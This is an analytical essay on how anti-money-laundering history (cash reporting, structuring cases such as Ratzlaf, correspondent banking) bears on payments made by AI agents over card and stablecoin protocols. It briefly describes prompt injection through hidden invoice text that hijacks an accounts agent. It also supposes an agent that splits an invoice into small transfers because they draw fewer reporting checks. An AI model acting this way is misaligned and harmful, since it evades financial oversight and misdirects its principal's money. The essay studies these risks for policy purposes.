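# What the history of anti-money-laundering enforcement predicts about policing payments by AI agents

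## How money-laundering controls work and how AI agents make payments

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful money. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions, keep records and report suspicious activity. The United States started with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and most other countries followed from the late 1980s. Half a century of enforcement has produced a large number of guilty pleas, settlements and fines, and the public records of many of these cases describe in some detail how a particular control failed.

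An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, including payments, without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. Since 2025, card networks, technology companies and cryptocurrency firms have been building ways for agents to pay. Lawmakers wrote the AML rules for human customers, human bank staff and payments at a human pace, so agents may revive some old failures and make others irrelevant. The enforcement record is probably the best evidence for telling these apart, though the way cases get into it makes it hard to interpret.

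### One criminal payment, from cash to property

Official guides usually split laundering into three stages. Placement gets the money into the financial system, layering moves it around until its origin is hard to see, and integration returns it to the criminal as apparently lawful wealth. Real schemes skip or combine stages, but the split helps show where each control acts. In a hypothetical case, a drug wholesaler has $300,000 in cash and secretly owns a company that runs two car washes.

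For placement, the wholesaler mixes the notes with the car washes' takings and pays them into the company's bank account. The bank had its first chance to notice something when it opened the account and had to carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what activity to expect from it. A car wash is supposed to bring in cash, so only the amount should look odd. In the United States the bank must also report cash transactions above $10,000. The law professor Kathryn Judge and the economist Anil Kashyap point out in *Anti-Money Laundering* that this figure has not changed since 1970, so inflation has pulled in more and more ordinary transactions. The bank also uses transaction monitoring, the automated screening of payments that raises alerts for staff to review. If the takings far exceed what two car washes could earn, the screening should raise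 an alert. A member of staff then either closes it or writes a suspicious activity report, which is a confidential report to the authorities (many countries call it a suspicious transaction report). An American bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects the facts. It must not tell the customer, and filing does not by itself stop the money.

For layering, the company wires $240,000 to a trading firm abroad for equipment that never arrives, and the trading firm sends the money on to a third company in another country. Two more controls apply here. In sanctions screening, each bank compares the names on the payment with government lists of people, firms and countries it is barred from dealing with. If a match is real, the bank must block the payment and often must also freeze the money. The travel rule requires institutions to pass identifying details of the payer and payee along with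 a transfer, so that the receiving institution can run its own checks. Both controls depend on names, so they do little against unlisted companies whose owner is hidden. Each bank also sees only its own part of the chain of transfers.

In the integration stage, the third company makes a sham loan to the wholesaler, who uses it to buy a flat. By this point prevention has mostly failed, and enforcement relies mainly on records. Banks must keep account and transfer records for years, so investigators who already suspect the wholesaler can trace the money back from the flat to the car wash. A court can then freeze the flat and order its forfeiture. Congress widened the forfeiture powers in 1986, in the same act that made money laundering a federal crime.

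Most of these controls produce information. Only a refused account, a sanctions match, a bank's own decision to hold a payment or an order from the authorities stops money. When a bank transfer takes a day or more and a launderer needs weeks, information can still arrive in time to be useful. It may not when software moves the money on within seconds.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

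The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, mainly to combat the laundering of drug money. Its recommendations have no legal force of their own, but FATF assesses countries against them and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere treat business with listed countries as riskier, which gives governments a reason to comply.

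In the United States, Congress left the Treasury Department wide discretion over the detailed rules. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), created in 1990, writes most of them, receives the reports and can fine firms. Other agencies do most of the inspecting. Bank supervisors, such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examine banks' AML programmes as part of their general examinations. FinCEN has delegated supervision of money services businesses, the non-bank firms that transfer or exchange money, to the Internal Revenue Service. Judge and Kashyap cite reports that this supervision is far from effective and that enforcement against such firms tends to come late. Federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases. They usually settle with large banks, often through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges and later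 drop them if the bank keeps to agreed terms. Nearly all countries have agencies that do these jobs, though they divide the work differently.

Anti-money-laundering rules have mostly grown in reaction to problems. Judge and Kashyap describe a largely one-way tightening, in which Congress repeatedly learned of a weakness and amended the law to cover it. They also write that closer scrutiny of banks gave launderers more reason to move money outside them, a side effect that matters for any new way to pay.

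### An agent buys a pair of shoes by card

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to find and buy running shoes in a certain size for under $120. The customer has already registered a card with the agent platform, a company that runs agents for many principals and connects them to payment services. The card network and the bank that issued the card supply a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions, and the platform does not give the agent the card number itself. In Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, the token belongs to a specific user, carries that user's spending rules and leaves a record of what the user intended, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mastercard Anticipates Surge in AI Agents Driving Digital Commerce*. Visa has a similar scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce.

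The agent picks a $104 pair of shoes and submits the token at the shop's checkout. The shop's bank sends an authorisation request through the card network to the customer's bank. The customer's bank checks the payment against the balance, the spending rules and its own fraud model, and approves or declines it within a second or two. The banks typically settle with each other in a day or so. If the wrong shoes arrive, the customer can dispute the charge. It is still unsettled who should then bear the loss, and Mastercard lists the retailer, the agent's developer and the customer who delegated the purchase as candidates.

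For AML purposes, little has changed. The customer's bank has identified the customer, the shop's bank has identified the shop, and both monitor the payments. The card network would like to keep this arrangement. Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards that consumers have already chosen, according to the trade press report *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026). The new element is the agent platform, which may have far more information than either bank about why a payment was made, and need not be a financial firm.

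But each card payment needs its own authorisation. In the survey *SoK*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) consider this a poor fit for agents that make many small payments during one task. Mastercard has since added a second scheme, Agent Pay for Machines, for frequent low-value payments between software systems.

### An agent buys a cent's worth of data with a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. Suppose a research agent needs one company record from a data seller who charges a cent. The agent controls a wallet, essentially a cryptographic key that can sign transfers, with some USDC in it, the stablecoin that dominates this kind of payment. The payment runs over x402, a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now looks after. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic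 Commerce?*, set out the sequence:

1. The agent requests the record from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", a web status code that had lain almost unused for decades, along with the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent of USDC to that address.
4. A facilitator, a third party that relays such authorisations, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
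5. The transfer appears on the public ledger and the seller's server releases the record.

The whole exchange takes about a second, includes no dispute procedure, and never requires anyone to ask who the agent's principal is. In conventional finance, a software agent cannot become a customer until an institution opens an account for it, as Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*. On a public blockchain, any person or program can create a wallet. AML controls still exist at the exchange that sold the USDC for dollars, the company that issues USDC and can freeze it, and the firm that eventually converts it back into dollars. Between those points, the ledger shows every amount and address but no names.

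x402 only handles the payment request and the payment. Several other protocols cover neighbouring parts of the job, and people often list them as rivals when they are partly complements.

- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, came from Google and deals with authorisation. It uses mandates, signed machine-readable records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.
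- The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, with contributions from Visa, launched in March 2026. It uses the same 402 reply but also allows sessions. The agent locks up some money at the start, signs a voucher for each small purchase and settles the total at the end.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants' catalogues and checkouts.

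MPP's sessions address the cost of network fees. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that these fees take roughly a fifth of a typical agent payment on Base, the Coinbase blockchain that carries much of x402. But sessions also make payments harder to investigate, because a public ledger that records only the final total doesn't show the individual purchases.

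The protocols can also work together. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes from a discussion that June, mentions a demonstration in which an agent used AP2 to find a service and x402 to start the payment. The notes also record a concern that developers are building most of this infrastructure outside the regulatory perimeter, which separates businesses that must follow financial rules from those that don't have to.

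### How much the agent decides, and for whom

People at that roundtable could not agree on what an agent is. Their examples ranged from "if I board a train, pay for it" to "find me the best price", which call for different supervision. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a security survey also titled *SoK*, offer a usable four-level scale. At Level 0, the software recommends and a person acts. At Level 1, the software carries out types of transaction that a person has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and the person decides the exceptions. At Level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review them periodically. At Level 3, people set only the goals and constraints. Mao and colleagues put tools that need a person to confirm each transaction in a separate category, co-pilots. Much of what companies advertise as agentic shopping fits this category.

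The level of autonomy says nothing about whose interests the agent serves, and for laundering that matters more. There are four cases.

- A delegated agent obeys an identified principal. An example is a manufacturer's accounts agent that matches invoices with orders and pays the suppliers.
- A hijacked agent has an identified principal, but an outsider has subverted it. One of the invoices contains hidden text that makes the accounts agent send the money to a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
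- A criminal agent works for a launderer, for instance by moving stolen money through a set of accounts that the launderer controls.
- An ownerless agent has no identifiable principal. Its operator may have dissolved, lost interest, or never left a name, while the software goes on paying from its wallet.

Each case tests a different control. With a delegated agent, due diligence on the principal covers nearly all the risk, and the remaining disputes are about the mandate. The Clifford Chance notes give the example of a buyer who set a limit of £200 and an agent that found the product for £202. With a hijacked agent, due diligence on the principal is useless because the payer is honest and the criminal receives the money. A criminal agent presents the familiar problem of a customer who lies. An ownerless agent has no principal to check. A single agent can also move from one case to another.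 The accounts agent, for example, can start the day as a delegated agent and be hijacked that afternoon, with the same credentials throughout.

From outside, the cases can be impossible to tell apart. Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days in the summer of 2026, about three a second, at roughly seven tenths of a cent each. Presumably somebody runs it. The ledger does not show who, or whether there is a language model behind it at all. Registries exist in which people can declare that an agent's address is theirs, but declaring is voluntary and most do not bother, as Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, reports in *Who's Actually Paying?*

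### How much agents really pay

Agents account for very little payment activity on the card networks, though the networks do not publish exact numbers. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, called the business "very small in the big scheme" of Visa's. The closest figures to a market share come from research that Mastercard cited in July 2026, which put agent-mediated purchases at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Those figures probably overstate how much agents pay for, since McInerney said in September that consumers shop with AI but are not yet handing agents control of payments (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments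 Haven't*, 2026).

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the best-known consumer experiment, supports the same conclusion. It let ChatGPT users buy from merchants inside the chat. In March 2026, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, the company announced that it would let merchants use their own checkouts and would focus on helping people find products, because the first version lacked flexibility. Walmart's conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT had been about a third of the rate when customers were sent to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The companies have not given up. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October and expected to double that within months, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported a broad partnership between Mastercard and OpenAI in November.

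Far more data are available for x402 because the ledger is public, but they are also much easier to misread. The Clifford Chance notes report that there had been over 150 million transactions by June 2026 and that volumes had fallen. Other counts range from 18 million to 199 million, partly because they cover different blockchains and periods, and their estimates of value vary widely.

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | After screening |
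|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | value already adjusted |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million possibly genuine demand |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million plausibly from agents |
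| Bitquery | five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | about 2.2 million agent payments a month outside two repeating loops |

Bitquery's total was in the billions because it counted every USDC transfer that used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402. Of that money, 88% went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that went through known x402 facilitators. Without that filter, their total for Base would have been $772 million.

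Even the filtered totals reflect little real commerce by agents. Ling and colleagues traced where the money went after each payment and found that 21% of the settlements were fictitious, meaning that the wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, though they accept that some of those clusters may be platforms doing honest internal bookkeeping. Inflating the count is cheap because the facilitator pays the fees, and they estimate that network fees for all 136.7 million settlements totaled about $356,000. Hodge removed self-payments and suspiciously concentrated flows, then tested how much of the remaining $25.6 million behaved like agent payments. A strict test gave 0.6% and a permissive one 7.5%. The strict test may well be too strict, since it classifies a wallet that keeps paying one price to one seller as an ordinary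 script, and many real agents have a single purpose.

The number of transfers fell after November 2025 and then partly recovered. Cryptopolitan (2026), a cryptocurrency newsletter, reports 20.1 million transfers in the record week that November, under a million in March 2026 and 8.7 million in the week of 17 August. That August week's transfers were worth $367,950 in total, or about four cents each. If the counts are comparable, the single Base wallet that Bitquery found would account for around a fifth of the week's transfers.

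Layering also involves moving money in circles between linked wallets, so an investigator looking for laundering on x402 would have to distinguish it from traffic that already resembles it. The figures above also measure only commerce. A launderer's agent could send ordinary bank transfers or plain stablecoin transfers instead of buying data over x402, and none of the counts would include them. Low adoption is therefore decent evidence that delegated agents are not yet moving much money, but it is hardly any evidence about agents used by criminals.

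### What past cases can predict

There is so little agent traffic to study that predictions have to rely heavily on the history of AML enforcement. A past case supports a prediction about agents only if its cause would also apply to them. Suppose a bank paid a large fine because its monitoring software skipped a whole class of transfers. An agent platform might also have automated screening and huge volumes, and still not share the bank's problem. If the bank left the transfers out because reviewing the extra alerts would have cost too much, it matters whether a platform would face the same cost. If a single manager hid the gap from the board, we can infer little about agents from the case.

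The larger difficulty is selection, because a failure enters the record only if somebody discovers it, an authority decides to pursue it, and the firm is within reach and worth the effort. The record omits banks with the same weakness that launderers happened not to exploit, and firms whose launderers nobody caught. A case can therefore show that a control can fail in a certain way, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many firms had the same weakness without a case following. The documents are also slanted, since prosecutors and the firm's lawyers negotiate a settlement's statement of facts, and it usually covers what was needed to close the case.

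The selection also makes the record less useful for agent payments. Supervisors examine banks closely and money services businesses much less, so the record contains a lot about banks and little about everyone else. For example, FinCEN told cryptocurrency firms in 2013 that existing AML rules applied to virtual currencies, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years afterwards, which Judge and Kashyap attribute to limited enforcement. The cases from those years showed little sign of trouble. The history is therefore a fairly good guide to agents' card payments, which run through banks, but a weaker one to their stablecoin payments, which run through facilitators and wallet providers that look more like the rarely examined firms.

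After a famous case, firms and regulators fix the weakness it exposed and launderers go elsewhere, so an exact repeat at the same kind of bank is often the least likely outcome. The same weakness is more likely to appear at a new kind of firm that never had to fix it.

A prediction from a past case is therefore useful only if the forecaster identifies the condition that caused the failure and says whether agent payments meet it. The forecaster should also say where the comparison fails and account for what agents have done in 2025 and 2026, and must state in advance what would prove the prediction wrong. Agent payment volumes are so small that almost any forecast about agents and laundering can go unrefuted for a while because nobody has looked.

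## Cash reports, split payments and the question of intent, 1970–1994

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 mainly to stop Americans from using foreign banks to launder criminal proceeds and evade income tax (Levi and Reuter 2006, *Money Laundering*). A 1972 Treasury regulation required banks, not their customers, to report cash transactions over $10,000. Laundering itself was not yet a crime, so the offence was failing to file the report.

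For about a decade, hardly anyone used the forms. Banks filed some 220,000 forms in 1980. Congress's auditors visited 27 federal law enforcement offices that year, and only nine made more than occasional use of them, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981). In six offices, officials had never heard of the reports or did not know how to get them. Bank supervisors believed that fewer than 2% of institutions were not complying, but their checks were cursory or nonexistent, and studies by the Treasury and the Customs Service suggested that many transactions went unreported. GAO concluded that nobody knew how well banks were complying. It recommended repealing the reporting requirements unless the Treasury could show within two or three years that they were worth the cost.

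### The Bank of Boston case

In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks over four years. Its $500,000 fine was a record, though it was about 0.04% of the unreported sum. The bank's chairman said that its lawyers had misread a regulation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*. The bank had also failed to report any of the $7.3 million in cash deposited by relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, the reputed head of organised crime in New England, because a branch manager had put the family on a list of exempt customers. That failure was harder to explain as a legal mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Assail ‘Abysmal’ Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering* reports that examiners in Massachusetts had ignored warnings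 from other Treasury officials in 1982.

Other banks then checked their own books, and several major ones admitted similar failures. The Treasury penalised Crocker National Bank $2.25 million over $3.98 billion in unreported cash, and Bank of America $4.75 million for 17,000 violations, or about $280 each. The Internal Revenue Service received 68,218 cash reports in January 1985. A year later it received more than 270,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986).

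That jump is probably the best evidence that banks had largely ignored the rule. If their cash business stayed about the same, roughly three quarters of reportable transactions had gone unreported. The true share was probably lower, since nervous banks also file reports when they aren't sure one is required. Banks probably changed their behavior mainly because of the publicity and the threat of a criminal record, since the fines were tiny compared with the sums involved. Better inspection doesn't seem to explain the change, because GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) found that supervisors still gave these examinations a low priority.

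### Splitting deposits becomes a crime

Some customers were avoiding the reports well before banks filed them reliably. A fifth of the investigators GAO interviewed in 1980 mentioned criminals who kept each transaction below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Operation Greenback, an undercover investigation in southern Florida, found drug dealers' couriers carrying cash into banks in amounts just under the threshold.

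Courts disagreed about whether this broke any law. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a First Circuit case, lists some of their decisions. One defendant had bought 14 cheques for about $9,900 each at 14 different institutions, and an appeals court held that nobody had to file a report. Another had sent helpers to 19 bank locations and converted more than $100,000 a day, with the same result. Other courts upheld convictions when all the pieces went through one bank on one day. In *Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit cleared a customer who had split $100,000 over several days. He had no duty to report anything, and his bank had committed no crime because it did not know that the transactions belonged together.

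Splitting therefore worked because the duty to report fell on the bank, and only the customer knew the total. In the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, Congress made laundering a crime and also prohibited structuring, which means splitting transactions so that each stays under a reporting or record-keeping threshold. Prosecutors had to show that the customer acted "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The Treasury also told banks to treat a customer's cash transactions on the same day as a single transaction.

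A bank can apply the Treasury's rule by adding up payments, without judging anyone's motives. But it can only add up payments it knows are connected, and the Treasury did not require much effort to find the connections. According to a notice to securities brokers on the website of FINRA, their self-regulatory body, brokers did not have to buy new systems to detect multiple same-day transactions. When cash was spread over several days or banks, prosecutors had to prove the purpose of splitting it.

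### Adding up what employees knew

In the Bank of New England case, a customer named James McDonough went to one teller on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. Each time he handed over two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank argued that each withdrawal was several small transactions. The First Circuit disagreed because the regulation defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, regardless of the number of cheques.

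The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank on all 31 counts. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge "is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under that instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The bank objected that this allowed a jury to convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

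The judge let the jury combine what different employees knew, but the offence also required wilfulness, and for that the jury had to find either an employee who deliberately failed to file or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. The case therefore doesn't let prosecutors prove a guilty mind just by adding together what innocent employees knew, though people sometimes read it that way. The prosecution also had plenty of evidence about individuals. A former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected McDonough was a bookmaker. The prosecution might well have won without the instruction on combined knowledge, which makes the case a weaker precedent for situations in which no individual knew enough.

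### What Ratzlaf had to know

The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino provided a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. Some banks said they would have to file a report, and he cancelled those purchases.

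Ratzlaf admitted that he meant to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the Court held, by five votes to four, that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people split cash for reasons that are not obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's reports would attract burglars. The dissenters replied that anyone who deliberately evades a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, so intent to evade should be enough.

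The dissenters seem to have judged the practical effect better. According to *2033. Structuring*, part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew about the structuring ban, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. The Treasury had considered making banks tell cash customers about the ban, which would have made such knowledge much easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring in September 1994. Since then prosecutors have not had to prove that defendants knew about the ban, but they must still prove that defendants intended to evade the reporting requirement.

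### A $9,600 invoice in 20 payments

The $10,000 cash report does not apply to agents' digital payments, but other thresholds do. American banks and money transmitters must record who is paying whom for transfers of $3,000 or more, and pass the details along under the travel rule. The duty to report suspicious activity generally starts at $5,000, with related payments added together. FinCEN (2025) still defines structuring as splitting cash transactions, but Congress extended the criminal statute in 2001 to cover evading some record-keeping rules, apparently including the $3,000 rule. Deliberately splitting electronic transfers to avoid that rule is therefore probably a crime too.

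Suppose a manufacturer's accounts agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $9,600. The owner has capped each payment at $500 so that a hijacked or confused agent cannot lose much at once. The agent applies the cap to each transfer rather than each purchase, and sends 20 stablecoin transfers of $480 through a regulated wallet company. A single transfer of $9,600 would have obliged the wallet company to record the details and pass them on, but none of the smaller transfers does. McDonough's several cheques counted as one transaction because he received one bundle of cash. By the same reasoning, the agent's 20 separate transfers are 20 transactions.

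Nobody in this example has committed structuring. The owner was thinking about theft. The agent had something like a purpose, but it was to comply with the cap or, as the owner might say, to get around it. This seems like the right legal result, although the information the rule exists to collect is still missing.

If the owner is instead a launderer who knows about the $3,000 rule and chose the $500 cap because of it, the 20 transfers look exactly the same. A jury could infer Ratzlaf's purpose from his conversation with a casino official and the purchases he abandoned in front of bank staff. The launderer has only changed a setting, perhaps to the same value that thousands of honest customers use. An agent platform's logs could help a lot if they contained a written instruction to avoid paperwork, which would be better evidence than a teller's memory, but a careful launderer would not write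 one.

The question of intent is hardest when the owner asks only for fast, cheap payment, and the agent discovers that smaller transfers attract fewer questions and splits the invoice for that reason. The purpose to evade, if that is the right description, then exists only in the software, which the law cannot convict. A court might attribute it to the owner's company, as courts attribute an employee's intent to an employer, but employees can themselves act wilfully in the legal sense, and it is doubtful that software can. No court seems to have ruled on this. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case the first time it happens than if the owner notices the pattern and lets it continue, since the Bank of New England jury could infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

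Combining what each party knows would probably not solve this. One agent may have the invoice total and another the payment cap, while the platform's compliance staff know the $3,000 rule and the wallet company sees the 20 transfers. If one company ran all of this, the Bank of New England ruling would support combining what its employees knew, though it is uncertain whether that extends to records that only software had read. The ruling covers only knowledge within a single corporation, so if several companies were involved, prosecutors would need to show conspiracy or that one company knowingly helped another. In the Bank of New England case itself, the judge directed an acquittal on the conspiracy charge. Even complete knowledge of the payments would not prove a purpose to evade.

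Flagrant indifference looks like a more promising theory against a platform that sees split invoices month after month and never investigates. The theory only works if the platform has a duty to report, and many platforms may fall outside the rules that impose one. Mao and colleagues propose identifying whoever deploys an agent and making the infrastructure operator responsible for monitoring. That would establish who has to look for split payments, but prosecutors would still have to prove why someone split them.

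Mao and colleagues also list splitting below AML thresholds among their 12 types of attack on agent commerce, though they do not test it. They write that authorisation limits help to block it. A limit on the total paid to one supplier does help, but a per-payment cap can cause the splitting, as in the invoice example. A better control would be to attach the mandate for the whole invoice to each transfer, so that the wallet company could add up the 20 payments as banks add up same-day cash. This should catch accidental splitting, but a launderer could still issue 20 separate mandates.

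### Prediction: agents will split payments, and intent will be hard to prove

Agents will often split payments into amounts below fixed thresholds, whether or not anyone intends it, and proof of intent will be the weak point in prosecutions. In the cash cases, these problems arose because the duty to report depended on the size of a single payment and fell on a firm that could not tell which payments belonged together. The same is true of agent payments, probably to a greater degree. A courier had to make another trip to a bank for each extra split, whereas an agent can split a payment again with very little effort.

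The comparison has two limits. Electronic transfers leave records even below the threshold, so investigators can often reconstruct a split payment afterwards, and agents' logs may preserve the kind of instructions that couriers received by word of mouth. The authorities also do not always need to prove intent to break the law. The 1986 Act, for example, allowed civil forfeiture of money involved in structuring without proof of wilfulness.

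Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. Based on Ling and colleagues' count, x402 payments on Base averaged about 32 cents, so most were far below any threshold for reasons unrelated to evasion. Nobody seems to have been prosecuted for structuring through an AI agent. FinCEN's guidance of October 2025 confirmed that banks need not file a suspicious activity report on cash transactions near $10,000 unless they have some reason to suspect evasion. This is sensible because many honest businesses make such deposits. But if honest agents routinely split invoices, a run of small transfers will be even weaker evidence of intent to evade.

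The prediction about splitting would be wrong if, by the end of 2029, data from large platforms or their supervisors showed that agents facing a per-payment cap nearly always ask for approval instead of dividing the payment. The prediction about intent is less certain, because juries can infer purpose from conduct and the logs may be very good. That prediction would be wrong if appeals courts upheld structuring convictions in cases where an agent chose the split and prosecutors had no evidence that any person wanted to avoid a report or record.

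## Correspondent banking: hidden customers and altered payment messages, 1990–2014

Together, the Bank of New England's employees knew enough about McDonough's withdrawals to report every one. In an international payment, the relevant facts are usually spread across several banks in different countries, and for a long time almost no rules required those banks to combine them.

A bank with no office in the United States usually makes dollar payments through an account at a bank that has one. The bank that provides the account is the correspondent, and the bank that uses it is the respondent. Suppose an importer abroad owes $50,000 to a factory that banks in Chicago:

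1. The importer instructs its own bank, which deducts $50,000 from the importer's dollar balance.
2. The importer's bank sends a payment message to its correspondent in New York, normally over SWIFT, the messaging network that most international banks use.
3. The New York bank deducts $50,000 from the respondent's account and passes it to the Chicago bank through an American clearing system.
4. The Chicago bank credits the factory.

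The importer's bank already holds its dollars in New York, and the importer has only a claim on that bank, so the payment moves no dollars across a border.

The New York bank's customer is the respondent, not the importer. If the message names the importer, the New York bank can check the name against sanctions lists. But the importer's bank keeps the file on who owns the importer and what business to expect from it, so the New York bank can't tell whether $50,000 is a normal payment for the importer. In *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts this limit and does not expect a bank in the middle of a payment to monitor the final customers as their own banks should.

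### Three banks and what each one knows

The New York bank knows even less if the respondent lets another bank use its account. This is nesting: access to a payment system through an intermediary's account, so that the institution at the top cannot see the final user. In a hypothetical chain, the importer banks with Island Bank, which has no American account and pays through Regional Bank, which does:

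Importer → Island Bank → Regional Bank → New York Bank → the factory's bank

| Institution | Its customer | What it can check itself | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Bank | the importer | the importer's identity, owners and business | the importer's account of each payment |
| Regional Bank | Island Bank | Island Bank's licence, owners and total traffic | Island Bank's checks on the importer |
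| New York Bank | Regional Bank | Regional Bank's licence, owners and total traffic | Regional Bank's checks on Island Bank, and Island Bank's on the importer |

New York Bank may not know that Island Bank exists. If Island Bank is careless or crooked, no bank effectively checks the importer, but the payment still reaches Chicago as a transfer from a respectable regional bank.

### BCCI and the Bank of New York

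The first big scandal of the period was at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which pleaded guilty in Florida in 1990 to laundering drug money. Regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991. BCCI had divided its business between companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands while running much of it from London, so its supervisors, too, each saw only part of the bank. It also secretly controlled a large Washington bank, First American, through others who held the shares on its behalf. In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with a standard that every international bank should have a home supervisor responsible for its worldwide business. This helped with supervision but did not help correspondent banks see who was using their accounts.

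The Bank of New York's Russian accounts exposed that gap. In 1996 Peter Berlin opened accounts for two companies, Benex and BECS, at a Manhattan branch. His wife, Lucy Edwards, a vice-president of the bank, helped him. About $7 billion from Russia passed through the accounts in three and a half years, according to the Justice Department's *The Bank of New York Resolves Parallel Criminal Investigations Through Non-prosecution Agreement* (2005). Employees in a one-room office in Queens used the bank's own software to send hundreds of wires a day on instructions from a bank in Moscow. The Moscow bank was using accounts held in the names of two small companies much as a respondent uses a correspondent account, but without the checks that a respondent should get.

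The bank had most of the clues. Some executives in its retail division thought Berlin was in the import and export business, and nobody verified this. Executives in another division understood that the companies only moved other people's money, but didn't ask whether the companies were licensed to do so. Staff twice tried to review the accounts for laundering. A manager told them the bank had no automated system for this and that the volume made a manual review impractical. The accounts also earned more fees than any others at the branch.

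It is less clear how much of the money was criminal. Berlin and Edwards pleaded guilty to offences that included running an illegal money transmission business, and they acknowledged that the network had helped Russians evade customs duties and taxes. But at their sentencing in 2006 the prosecutor said the money "was used really for all sorts of purposes, many of them entirely innocuous" (CNNMoney, 2008). The judge gave them probation and six months of house arrest. Prosecutors never charged the bank, which paid a $14 million fine over the case, according to Fortune's *U.S. prosecutors refute Russian claim in suit against Bank of New York* (2008). So the bank got into trouble mainly because it didn't know what payments it was handling, and it would have done so even if every payment had been honest.

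### The Senate investigation

In February 2001, after a year's work, the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Correspondent Banking*. They had surveyed 20 banks and studied ten high-risk foreign banks in detail. They concluded that American banks generally treated any valid foreign banking licence as sufficient proof of good standing.

Some of the licensed banks had little or no physical presence. Hanover Bank was licensed in Antigua but operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland, and the Irish banking authorities did not know it had any connection with the country. It reached the dollar system through Standard Bank in Jersey, which had an account at Harris Bank International in New York. This is an example of the nested chain in the table. One offshore bank let at least half a dozen shell banks (banks with no physical presence anywhere)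 use its American accounts. American banks rarely asked respondents whether other banks were using their accounts, and several learned from the Senate staff that they were moving money for banks they had never heard of.

Perhaps the most useful finding was that American banks usually examined a foreign bank's management, finances, reputation and regulators when they lent it money, but not when they only sold it wire transfers for a fee. High-risk banks seldom borrowed, so they got the least scrutiny. The American banks evidently knew how to investigate a foreign bank and did so when their own money was at stake.

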